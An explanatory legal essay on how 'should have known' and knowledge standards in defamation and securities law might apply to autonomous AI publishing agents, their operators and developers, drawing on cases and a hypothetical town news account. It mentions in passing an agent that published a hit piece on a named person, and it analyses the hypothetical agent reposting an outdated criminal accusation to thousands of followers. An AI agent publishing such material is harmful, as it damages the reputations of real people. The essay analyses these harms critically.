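# What a "should have known" standard would mean for AI agents that publish

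## What "should have known" means for software that publishes

Courts in many fields hold people responsible for facts they did not know. A newspaper that never called the person it accused can lose a case because a reasonable newspaper would have found out the truth. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which a court attributes to someone who did not know a fact but had reason to know it or should have known it. Actual knowledge means awareness of the fact. Judges developed the doctrine of constructive knowledge for people and the companies that employ them. AI publishing agents now write posts, forward messages and boost other people's material without a person approving each item. One of them, running under the name MJ Rathbun, has published a hit piece on a named person. No court is known to have applied a knowledge test to such an agent's own inferences, so deciding what an agent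 should have known requires extending existing law by analogy.

Suppose a publishing agent runs a news account for a small town. Its standing instructions, which it reads at the start of every run, include the current mayor's name. One morning it fetches a post reporting that police have charged the treasurer of a youth football club with stealing the club's money. The post names the treasurer, has no date, and quotes a mayor who left office six years ago. The agent reposts it to 4,000 followers with the words "Worrying news". The charge was real, but prosecutors dropped it within months, and a search for the treasurer's name would have found a report of this.

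The agent knew that the post was undated and accused a named man of a crime. It had reason to know that the accusation was old, because the two mayors' names together indicate the post's age. Nothing in front of it showed that prosecutors had dropped the charge, which is the fact that makes the repost so harmful. Only the broadest test, "should have known," can cover that fact, and whether it does depends on whether the agent ought to have searched before repeating a criminal accusation. Facts about the agent can't settle this alone, because somebody has to decide how much checking a publisher owes to the people it writes about.

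### How a publishing agent works

Applying the standard to software requires defining what "knew" means for software. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts language models, which produce content on request, with agents, which take an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with external tools under limited human oversight. An agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next and that retains much general information from that text. Surrounding software lets the model call tools such as a search engine, a browser or a posting account. At each step the model works from its context window, the limited text it can process at once. In the example, that window holds the operator's instructions, the fetched post and the results of any earlier searches.

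Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list the size of this window as a weakness of current agents because it limits how complex a sequence of actions an agent can sustain. Many agents therefore keep memory files, which are notes the agent writes in one session and can read in a later one. A scheduler may also start the agent every half hour when nobody is at the keyboard. The 4,000 followers then see the post before the operator does.

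In the example, the mayor's name was in the context window, which is the closest software comes to having a fact in hand. If it had been on a website, finding it would have required a search, which is an inquiry. A name in an unopened memory file, or in what the model learned during training, falls between the two, and the law has no settled way to classify it.

### The ladder of fault

Knowledge tests are part of a scale courts use to grade fault. The scale runs from strict liability, where fault is irrelevant, up to actual knowledge, and the injured person has to prove more at each step up.

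| Rung | What the injured person must show | Applied to the repost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The defendant caused the harm, whatever care they took | The repost is enough |
| Negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would | A reasonable publisher would have noticed the old mayor, or searched, before reposting |
| Recklessness | The defendant went ahead despite a serious and obvious risk | The danger of repeating a stale accusation was plain, and the repost went out anyway |
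| Wilful blindness | The defendant suspected the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it | The agent's records show a suspicion that the case had collapsed and a decision to skip the search for that reason |
| Actual knowledge | The defendant was aware of the fact | The report of the dropped charge was in the text the agent processed |

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, shows the difference between negligence and recklessness most clearly. In the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Mens Rea*, a reckless person disregards a risk, while a negligent person fails to perceive a risk of which he "should be aware". Because the Code deals with crimes, it requires a gross departure from ordinary standards for both. In a civil case, a lack of reasonable care is normally enough for negligence.

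Even courts can confuse these standards. In the American case *Hard Rock Café v. Concession Services* (1992), the owner of the Hard Rock trademarks sued a company that ran flea markets. A stallholder there was selling counterfeit Hard Rock T-shirts with cut labels for $3, when genuine ones cost over $14. The market's manager walked round about five times a day and had seen the shirts. The trial judge found the company wilfully blind, mostly because it had failed to take precautions. The appeal court vacated the judgment because wilful blindness requires a person to suspect wrongdoing and deliberately fail to investigate. The trial judge had described something closer to negligence, which was not enough for liability here. The company was liable if it knew or had "reason to know" of the counterfeits. The appeal court held that this required the company to understand what a reasonably prudent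 person would understand, but not to look for violations.

The higher standards of fault fit software badly because they depend on what someone suspected or meant to avoid. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention might immunise their use from liability. They propose objective standards instead, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. They would apply reasonableness even where a human defendant could insist on proof of recklessness or knowledge, as under the actual malice rule in US defamation law. They reason that such requirements exist to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of valuable speech, and that a program cannot be frightened. But a person who runs a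 town news account with such a program can be, and may well switch it off rather than be liable for every careless repost. Ayres and Balkin say little about such operators, which weakens their argument. Their proposal does not bind any court.

### Reason to know, should know and notice

The usual American definitions come from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law, which courts often follow but are not bound by. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a person has *reason to know* a fact when they have information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it or act on the assumption that it is true. A person *should know* a fact when someone of reasonable prudence and intelligence would find it out in performing a duty to another, or would act on the assumption that it is true. Under both tests, a person of superior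 intelligence is judged by that intelligence.

*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) illustrates the difference with an estate agent selling a house. If she sees small piles of sawdust round the foundations, knows that they indicate termites and decides not to look further, she has reason to know of the termites. If she never inspects the house, she has nothing to infer from, and she *should know* of the termites only if she had a duty to inspect. In the reposted accusation, the old mayor's name is a visible sign, like the sawdust. The dropped charge is like the termites in the uninspected house, and it counts against the publisher only if there was a duty to search.

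The border is less clear in practice. DeMott explains the sawdust case with a court's phrase about information sufficient "to awaken inquiry", which suggests some obligation to look. The English decision in *Baden*, which she also cites, distinguishes knowledge of circumstances that would indicate the facts to an honest and reasonable person from a weaker category, knowledge of circumstances that would only put such a person on inquiry. The treasurer's case shows why the distinction matters. A charge brought six years ago has very probably ended by now, in a conviction, an acquittal or a withdrawal, so its age gives a publisher a reason to check the outcome but doesn't indicate what the outcome was. Anyone who writes a standard for agents using the words "reason to know" should specify whether a fact of this kind is enough.

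Notice is broader than knowledge. Under section 1.04(4) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty owed to another person. The Maine Legislature's *Knowledge and notice* defines notice more narrowly, as actual knowledge, receipt of a notification, or reason to know from all the facts known at the time, and omits "should know". Under Maine's wording, the account would have no notice of the dropped charge on the morning of the repost, but it would have notice if the treasurer then wrote to its published address and explained. The same statute treats a person as notifying another by taking the steps reasonably required to inform them, "whether or not the other person learns of it", so an operator would be unwise to rely on an inbox that no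 person or agent reads.

### Faulting someone for evidence they never had

Goldberg (2015), in *Should have known*, argues that a person should have known a fact when they do not know it and others have, or would have, legitimate expectations about their knowledge that they could meet only by knowing it. His controversial claim is that this can be true even of someone who was in no position to know, given the evidence they had. He defends faulting such a person, though doing so can seem unfair. The standard example is a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria do. Her belief may fit everything she has read, but her patients were still entitled to expect her to keep up with the research.

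For Goldberg, the entitlement comes mainly from roles within a legitimate social practice, such as medicine, and from the moral and epistemic standards that people generally apply to one another. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg 2021) adds more specific kinds, such as expectations that someone has completed an inquiry or consulted an expert. The person with the expectation need not have the missing fact in mind, as long as they are entitled to expect responsible conduct that would have led to it. The town account's followers have never heard of the dropped charge, but the conditions hold if they are entitled to expect a news account to check a criminal accusation before repeating it, and checking would have revealed the truth. Goldberg's legitimate expectation thus plays much the same role as the Restatement's duty to another.

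Several critics think this misplaces the fault. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* discusses Goldberg's case of Jackie, who neglects something Jill was entitled to expect of her and so wrongly believes that they need only apples from the market. The objection is that Jackie was irresponsible, but her belief fit the evidence she had. Whichever side is right, the distinction is useful to anyone reviewing an agent's mistake, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. An agent that overlooks the old mayor's name has reasoned badly from the text in its context window, while an agent that never searches has gathered too little text.

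Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, asks which expectations create an obligation. His example is a professor who always returns her referee reports within a week. Her colleagues reasonably predict that the next one will also arrive within a week, but she breaks no rule if it takes longer. By the same reasoning, readers of an agent that has dated its last thousand posts can predict that it will date the next one, but the agent has no duty to do so unless something else, perhaps a published policy, creates one.

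A more worrying objection is that social expectations can be missing or bad. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* describes a hypothetical society with no practice of sharing information about sexual assault. If expectations come only from such practices, nobody there has to heed what victims report. Publishing agents raise a milder version of the problem, because if readers come to assume that automated accounts check nothing, a standard based on readers' expectations will stop requiring checks. Negligence law partly avoids this, because American courts treat trade custom as evidence of reasonable care but can still find the whole trade careless.

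Goldberg's theory also concerns people, who can answer for what they say. *AI assertion* argues that a system can make assertions only if those it deals with can impose sanctions on it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that if machines cannot be responsible for their actions, nobody can hold them to account for the epistemic value of their outputs either. Both arguments count against blaming the agent, but they don't change what readers may expect of the people who run the account. Goldberg's theory doesn't require blame either, since he treats "should have known" and culpable ignorance as separate judgements.

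### Four acts and three parties

What others may expect of an agent depends on what it did with the material. *Composing* means stating something in its own words and on its own account. *Summarising* means condensing someone else's text, which can introduce errors the source did not contain, as when "police charged him in 2020" becomes "police have charged him". *Forwarding* means passing an item on unchanged. *Amplifying* means increasing an item's reach without restating it, by upvoting or recommending it. These acts can overlap. An agent that reposts an accusation forwards it, and if it adds the comment "Worrying news", it also composes a little and endorses the accusation. Others may expect the most of an agent when it composes. As Benton points out, many philosophers hold that anyone who flatly asserts a claim ought to know it, so "you should have known" can be a fair reproach even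 when there was no evidence to find, though it is harder to justify for an upvote.

The repost involves three parties, and the fact that matters under a "should have known" standard is different for each. The *developer* trained the model, so the question is whether it should have known that the model tends to ignore missing dates. The *operator* set up the agent and runs it, and should perhaps have known that an unsupervised account with no instruction to search would eventually repeat a false accusation. The *platform* hosts the post and may know nothing about the agent, so the question is usually whether it should have known about this post. Sometimes another company sells a ready-made agent built on the developer's model, and that company then does some of the work of both developer and operator.

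Existing law offers ways to hold an operator liable. Gabison and Xian describe liability for negligent selection, where someone picks an agent without reasonable care, and for negligent supervision, where they fail to monitor it. They also set out an argument for looking beyond the operator: the law should place liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and users often cannot detect or repair a defect in an agent. In the treasurer's case, this argument could support holding either the developer or the operator liable. Only the developer can change how the model reads an undated post, but the operator could have added one line telling the agent to search before repeating any criminal charge.

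### A rule of liability and a specification

"Should have known" can serve as a rule for deciding which people and companies pay for harm. It can also serve as a specification of agent behavior that developers can train towards and auditors can test against. Either can exist without the other. If a legislature made operators strictly liable for what their agents publish, no court would ask what an agent should have inferred, but every operator would still want an agent that notices when the mayor it names has left office. A developer could also train its model to search before repeating accusations in a country where nobody would be liable for the result.

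Ayres and Balkin come close to adopting the liability rule alone. They compare a language model to a defectively designed product and ask whether the designer took reasonable care in training, filtering and testing. They reject the comparison to a careless journalist because, they argue, the law expects journalists to investigate their sources and language models do not work that way. That reasoning suits a chatbot answering from its training better than an agent with a search tool, which can look up the treasurer before it posts. Even under their approach, a court judging the design would want to know what a well-designed agent does with an undated accusation, and a specification would be evidence of that.

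The standard also has to be more precise in an agent's specification than in court. A court can decide what was reasonable after the harm, on the facts of a single case and with the report of the dropped charge in evidence. The agent has to act earlier, with only the post and its instructions, so its specification has to define which warning signs should trigger a search and what the agent should do if the search finds nothing.

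## The standard for false statements about people

Defamation law lets a person sue when someone publishes a false and damaging statement about them, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person. It has separate rules for those who write an accusation, those who repeat it and those who only deliver it. In the United States, the person suing must normally also prove fault, and the degree of fault required depends largely on whether they are a private person or a public figure.

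The post about the football club's treasurer was accurate when someone wrote it, because police had charged him. Years later, the town account reposted it to 4,000 people with no date and the words "Worrying news", which implied that he faces the charge now. Courts judge a statement by what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, and by that standard the repost is false.

### Private people and public figures

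*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the minimum standard in American law for false statements about private people. A magazine that promoted the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, had called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. Its managing editor had made no effort to check. The Supreme Court held that each state may set its own standard, as long as it requires some fault. Most states chose negligence. The treasurer is almost certainly a private person, so in most states he would have to prove negligence.

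Under the commentary to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, how thoroughly a publisher should check depends on the urgency of the publication, the interest it serves and the damage it would do if it proved false. All three factors favor careful checking in the town account's case. An undated post has no deadline, the followers had no pressing need for it, and an accusation of stealing from a youth club can get a man fired. An agent with a search tool also has less excuse for not checking than a reporter at the end of a shift, because its search takes seconds.

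Public officials and public figures have to prove much more. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) concerned an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, which got several facts wrong. The Supreme Court held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving actual malice. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. It does not require spite. The court later extended the rule to public figures. If the undated post had accused the town's present mayor of taking bribes, the mayor could not win just by proving that the account failed to search.

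Recklessness here requires that the publisher in fact had serious doubts about the truth, so even serious carelessness is not enough. The Supreme Court applied this test in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), where a candidate for office in Louisiana read out on television a union member's allegations that a deputy sheriff had taken money from a union leader. The candidate had not checked the allegations with anyone else who might have known, but the Court held that this did not prove recklessness. Publishers cannot escape liability just by swearing that they believed the story, however. A jury may infer doubt if the publisher made the story up, relied wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, circulated something wildly improbable, or had "obvious reasons to doubt" the informant or the report.

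In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court also held that deliberately avoiding the truth can show actual malice, although failure to investigate does not by itself show it. An Ohio newspaper had reported a witness's claim that a candidate for judge offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida in return for their help with an investigation. The reporters never interviewed the sister, who was best able to confirm or deny the story, and nobody at the paper listened to a tape the candidate had supplied of an earlier interview.

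Under both tests, somebody must actually have had doubts, and if the publisher is an organisation, it must be the people responsible for the publication. A line in an agent's log reading "this may be out of date" therefore does not clearly count as anyone's doubt. An operator's own conduct is easier to judge. Suppose the operator has already seen the account repeat several outdated accusations, and then tells it to stop searching for follow-up stories because they make posts less popular. The operator's conduct would be similar to the Ohio newspaper's.

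Someone writing a specification can use the same evidence without deciding whether software doubts anything. The *St. Amant* list is easy to turn into conditions under which an agent should hold an item back: a lone anonymous source, a wildly improbable claim, or an informant who has been wrong before. *Harte-Hanks* suggests that an agent should also hold an item back when it has identified the one search that would settle the matter and has not run it. Invention, which is also on the *St. Amant* list, matters most for an agent that composes, since a language model can add an accusation that appears in nothing it has read. An agent that forwards is repeating someone else's claim, so the reasons for doubt will usually lie in the item or its source.

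### Repeating an accusation and passing it on

The town account repeated an accusation that someone else had made, but that is generally no defence. Under section 578 of the Restatement, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had originally published it. Adding "reportedly" or naming the source does not change this. There are exceptions, notably for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, but a report that announces a charge and leaves out its withdrawal would be hard to defend as fair.

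Bookshops, libraries and newsstands are held to a more lenient standard. Under section 581, someone who "only delivers or transmits" another person's defamatory material is liable only if they know or have reason to know of its defamatory character. This creates no duty to search, so a newsagent does not have to read every paper on the rack. According to the Restatement's commentary, however, a shop takes more of a risk if it stocks an author or publisher with a record of scandalous books.

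It is doubtful that a forwarding agent can use this rule, because a newsagent sells the whole paper, whereas the town account picked one post out of thousands and showed it to its followers. If the rule did apply, the treasurer could easily lose, because the old mayor's name showed only that the post was old, not that the charge had been dropped. Adding "Worrying news" weakens the account's position, because it then did more than deliver the post. An American court may never reach these questions when someone else wrote the material, because Section 230, a federal statute, often blocks the claim.

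Since *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, a Florida case of 1933, American courts have recognised a wire-service defence for newspapers that reprint news agency stories, though not every state has adopted it. In its usual form, it protects a publisher that took the story from a reputable newsgathering agency, did not know it was false, saw nothing in the story itself to suggest an error, and reprinted it without substantial change. An agent that reposts an Associated Press report word for word fits these conditions well. One that summarises the report may lose the defence for errors the summary introduces.

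The defence also depends on having a source that a publisher can reasonably trust. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) imagines a reporter who asks an AI system about a college football player and prints the answer unchecked. The system has confused him with a namesake arrested for drink-driving. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. Lambert advises news organisations to vet AI output as they would information from any other source. Publishing agents often take material from other automated accounts, which a court seems unlikely to treat as reputable agencies.

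Britain has put a similar defence into statute. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant escapes liability by showing three things: that they were not the author, editor or publisher of the statement, that they took reasonable care, and that they neither knew nor had reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act lists what a court must consider in judging the last two:

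- how much responsibility the defendant had for the content or for the decision to publish it
- the nature or circumstances of the publication
- the previous conduct or character of the author, editor or publisher

This list would suit a forwarding agent well because its factors are control, context and the source's record. But the operator may be excluded from the defence as an editor. The Act defines an editor as someone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the content *or the decision to publish it*, and an operator whose agent selects posts arguably has that responsibility. The defence is even less likely to apply if the agent composes the posts, because the words have no other author. The company hosting the account has a much stronger claim to the defence, at least until someone complains. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), an internet provider received a fax explaining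 that a message on its server was a forgery, but left the message up for about ten days. The High Court held that the provider could not rely on section 1 for the period after the fax.

### When nobody could have known

American courts have so far applied defamation law to chatbots and search summaries rather than to agents that post by themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, the journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. The answer falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length. Walters lost on three independent grounds.

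One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings about this, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Within 90 minutes, he established that the accusation was false. Another ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

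Fault was the ground most relevant to a "should have known" standard. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make false statements. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and he had none. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but he offered no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce such errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut him.

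Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard against which a court would measure it. People who run posting agents, by contrast, have no settled practice to cite. A claimant like the treasurer would have to prove what a reasonable operator does, probably through an expert. If many operators followed a published specification, both sides could base their arguments on it.

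Operators can otherwise take little comfort from *Walters*. Lambert lists questions the case left open, including what happens when many people receive an output, when they believe it, when others repeat it, and when the person concerned has already complained. Most of these questions apply to the town account. Its 4,000 followers had not asked a chatbot a question, and they had no particular reason to doubt what the account posted. The court's reasoning about a sceptical reader therefore applies poorly here, and an operator would have to rely on its reasoning about fault.

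### When someone had complained

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of a Delaware court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a suit by a filmmaker and activist who says that Google's AI products generated false statements linking him to crimes. Starbuck, who had complained repeatedly, is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of the statements is true.

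Starbuck complained on X about an earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google's accounts and executives. He wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received the letters. All 22 statements came after those letters. Google's lawyers objected that he had not shown what the letters contained or that they had reached the right people. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the system's output, who could have acted and did not. The letters may turn out to provide evidence that someone could have known, which was absent in *Walters*.

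Notice matters more for a language model than for a newspaper because the model can repeat a false accusation. Courts assess actual malice at the time of publication, and a complaint about a newspaper article normally arrives afterwards. A language model can produce the same accusation for another reader the next day, which is arguably a new publication by a company that now knows of the objection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, noted when Starbuck sued that continuing to publish after company executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough for actual malice. The same would hold for an agent that returns to a story about the treasurer after he has complained.

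But the decision shows only that Starbuck's case might succeed. At this stage, Delaware requires only that recovery be "reasonably conceivable", which Adams explained as possible rather than probable. Federal courts set a higher standard, plausibility. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the system a fabricator and then rely on its figures. Under Delaware's standard, Adams accepted the number for now, because rejecting it would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

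Google also argued that warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on the output, and that they counted against any finding of malice. Adams did not reject the argument. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, so she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the statements about Starbuck had seen them. The court in *Walters* had that evidence. An operator who hopes to rely on a disclaimer should expect the same questions. A profile line reading "automated, may contain errors" does not appear in a screenshot of a post, and many followers will never open the profile.

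Adams also mentioned an allegation that Google's AI fabricated the sources for its claims. Courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice because a reporter who invents a source knows that it doesn't exist. But a language model can produce a plausible citation the same way it produces any other text, so an invented source is much weaker evidence of what anyone at the company knew. Software can often catch invented sources, though. An agent's records list the pages it fetched, and a simple check before posting could reject any citation to a page that isn't on the list.

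Complaints are also central to *Keene v. Google*. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that the summaries conveyed facts, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on a website that follows AI litigation. He treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether any disclaimer had appeared.

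Keene's amended complaint of 14 October raises the question of whether a complaint about one false statement should put a company on notice about different ones later. He says that he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that it apologised for an unknown error. Of the statements he adds from 2026, one repeats that he is serving a life sentence, while another calls him a former drug-dealing kingpin. Nobody could have warned Google about the kingpin claim in May 2025, but a company that knows its system has mistaken a man for a murderer has good reason to check more carefully what else the system produces about him. A specification could require an agent that has received a substantiated complaint to check every later claim about that person.

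### The Munich injunction

Google fared worse over its AI Overviews in Germany, where the claimants sought an injunction rather than damages. The Regional Court Munich I, LG München I (2026), ruled for two related publishing companies on 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26. When someone typed one company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had conflated the publishers with unrelated firms, and a law firm's warning it cited did not mention the publishers.

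The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it summarised and assessed the results in its own words and under its own headings, made claims that none of the linked pages made, and came from a system whose algorithms only Google could influence. The court also reasoned that if Google were not answerable, there would be a gap in protection, because the publishers could hardly sue the linked websites for things they had never said.

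Under German law, a court can order a person to stop an unlawful interference even if they were not at fault. The Munich court therefore did not hold that Google should have known about the error before anyone complained. Google relied on a rule from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, under which a search engine must act on ordinary search results only after specific notice of an obvious violation. The Munich judges accepted that a duty to check might begin only with notice, but did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. They refused, however, to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google could compare the overview with its source pages without contacting their writers, and it had not done so even after the complaint.

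The court was also unpersuaded by the argument that users could check the links themselves. The overview was complete and understandable on its own, so readers had no particular reason to look further. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its use if everyone treated it as unreliable and opened every link.

The injunction is only interim, and four days later a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, the court declined to treat the summaries as the operator's own commercial communication because users understand that they come from other websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not strictly conflict, but they rest on different views of how readers understand the summaries.

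For publishing agents, the German distinction is roughly between composing and forwarding. A write-up of the treasurer's case in the agent's own words is very close to the Munich overview. An unchanged repost is closer to a list of links, although German courts also ask whether a reasonable reader would think the account had taken responsibility for the content. The words "Worrying news" might suggest that it had, though courts are slow to assume this.

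### Answering for an agent as for an employee

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling and would go further. They argue that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it as one. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so replacing them with software should not remove the liability. Their precedent is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline unsuccessfully argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

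This is a strong answer to Google's claim in Munich that it only displayed other people's information, because nobody else wrote the sentence linking the publishers to a scam. It is also a good answer to an operator who blames the agent, because otherwise a business could avoid liability by replacing its writers with an agent.

The comparison with employees settles who pays, but not what the injured person must prove. American defamation law does not make a company liable for every inaccuracy in its writers' work, though Schneier and Sanders write as if it did. Under *Gertz*, states cannot hold a newspaper liable without fault, so it can win if its reporter made a reasonable mistake about a private person. If the reporter wrote about a senator, a court would ask what the reporter believed. An agent may have no belief to examine. The choice is then between examining the people around the agent,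 as in *Walters*, and judging the agent's conduct by an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin propose.

Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some uses of agents unprofitable. They cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews, and calculate that at more than five trillion searches a year this means 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, and they concede that most of the errors are benign. An objection based on scale has some force for Google but very little for most operators. For example, a town news account might publish a dozen items a day, of which perhaps one accuses somebody of something, and searching for that person's name takes almost no effort.

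### Before and after a complaint

The rules differ most in what they would require an agent to do before anyone complains. Courts made them for people and companies, so the table applies them to agents by analogy.

| Rule | Before a complaint | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, for private people | Check an accusation as a reasonable publisher would, including its date and outcome | Check the post again and correct it if it is wrong |
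| Actual malice, for public figures | Hold back items with obvious reasons for doubt, and never skip a search to avoid its result | Treat a credible complaint as a reason for doubt about every later post on the subject |
| Distributor rule, section 581 | Act on signs already in hand, with no duty to search | Stop passing the item on if the complaint gives reason to know it is defamatory |
| Wire-service defence | Use reputable agencies, read for signs of error and change nothing of substance | Stop relying on the agency's reputation for that story |
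| Defamation Act 1996, section 1 | Take care in proportion to control over the content and the source's record | Remove the item promptly if there is reason to believe it is defamatory |
| Munich ruling | No settled duty to check, although a court can still order the operator to stop | Compare the text with its sources, even if the error is not obvious |

The rules largely agree once someone has complained, so an operator first needs a way to receive complaints. The Munich publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A small operator who doesn't check its inbox could miss a complaint entirely while a scheduler kept starting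 the agent every half hour.

The complaint also has to reach the agent. If the treasurer writes to the operator, who only deletes the repost, the agent may find the same undated item next week and post it again. A note in the agent's memory file giving the man's name, the disputed claim and the result of the check would prevent this. The note would also give a court evidence of what the operator did once it knew about the complaint.

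A correction should reach the people who saw the accusation, which for the town account means a new post to the same followers. Many American states have retraction statutes that limit damages when a publisher corrects an error promptly or when the injured person never asks for a correction. But as Adams noted in *Starbuck*, courts have allowed a refusal to retract to support an inference of actual malice.

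But people also object to accurate reports about themselves, and if an agent deleted whatever anyone disputed, officials could remove true reports that embarrassed them. The agent should instead stop repeating the claim, run the search that the complaint suggests, and compare the results with the post. For the treasurer, a single search would find the report that the charge was dropped. If a search finds nothing either way, the agent should leave the accusation out of new posts and pass the complaint to a person.

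## The standard for information that moves markets

Shareholders who sell on false news about a company in the minutes before a correction lose money, but defamation law gives them no claim because the news wasn't about them. Securities law protects them instead. In Europe, it covers publishers who ought to have known the news was false, while the main American rule requires something close to dishonesty.

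### The European test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, counts spreading information as market manipulation under Article 12(1)(c) if:

- a person disseminates it through the media, the internet or any other means, and rumours are included
- it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument, or it holds the price at an artificial level
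- the person "knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading"

The standard doesn't require a motive, a profit or even a change in the price. Suppose the town account passes on a false rumour that the listed company that owns the local brickworks is about to close it. The account has only 4,000 followers, but the company is small enough that a few worried shareholders among them could move its share price. The operator's best defence would probably be that nothing suggested the rumour was false.

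The operator, rather than the agent, would be in breach, because the European Union's definition of a person covers only human beings and legal entities. The regulation applies to conduct outside the EU if it concerns an instrument traded within the EU. Where a company is responsible, national law can extend liability to individuals who took part in the decision. It is unsettled whether someone who wrote an agent's instructions took part in a decision to publish an item they never saw.

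### The fake Vinci press release

A French case shows how demanding the test can be. At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, the Bloomberg News desk in Paris that turns press releases into instant headlines received a hoax email that appeared to come from Vinci, a large construction group. The email said that an audit had found accounting irregularities, that Vinci had in fact made a loss, and that it had dismissed its finance director. The desk published its first headline at 16:06:04. Vinci's shares fell 18.28%, and investors who sold after the headlines lost €6.5 million.

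The French market regulator, the AMF (2019), fined Bloomberg €5 million for spreading information it ought to have known was false. The Paris Court of Appeal reduced the fine to €3 million, and in February 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld that decision. Its ruling appears in English in the CJEU's *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024).

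The judges found several warning signs in the release. Its tone was sensational, and it used English legal phrasing although Vinci wrote to Bloomberg only in French. It also hinted at insolvency less than a month after Vinci had reported healthy finances. The journalists had looked at the document's date, place and general appearance, but they had not read all 590 words or seen the sender's address. Vinci's website would have shown them that the company had published no such release.

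The ruling connects the two American tests described earlier. The journalists could see the release's odd phrasing, which, like the sawdust round the house, gave them a reason to doubt it. That reason created a duty to check Vinci's website, where they would have found the entry missing. An agent could have read the release and fetched the website within the same 64 seconds.

Bloomberg's own rules also counted against it, because its guide told journalists to confirm that a press release was authentic and to check any surprising detail. Its software could also flag unfamiliar email addresses. An operator who publishes a careful specification for its agent and then ignores it should expect a regulator to cite that specification against it. This gives operators some reason to promise little, which is an argument for having someone else set the minimum standard.

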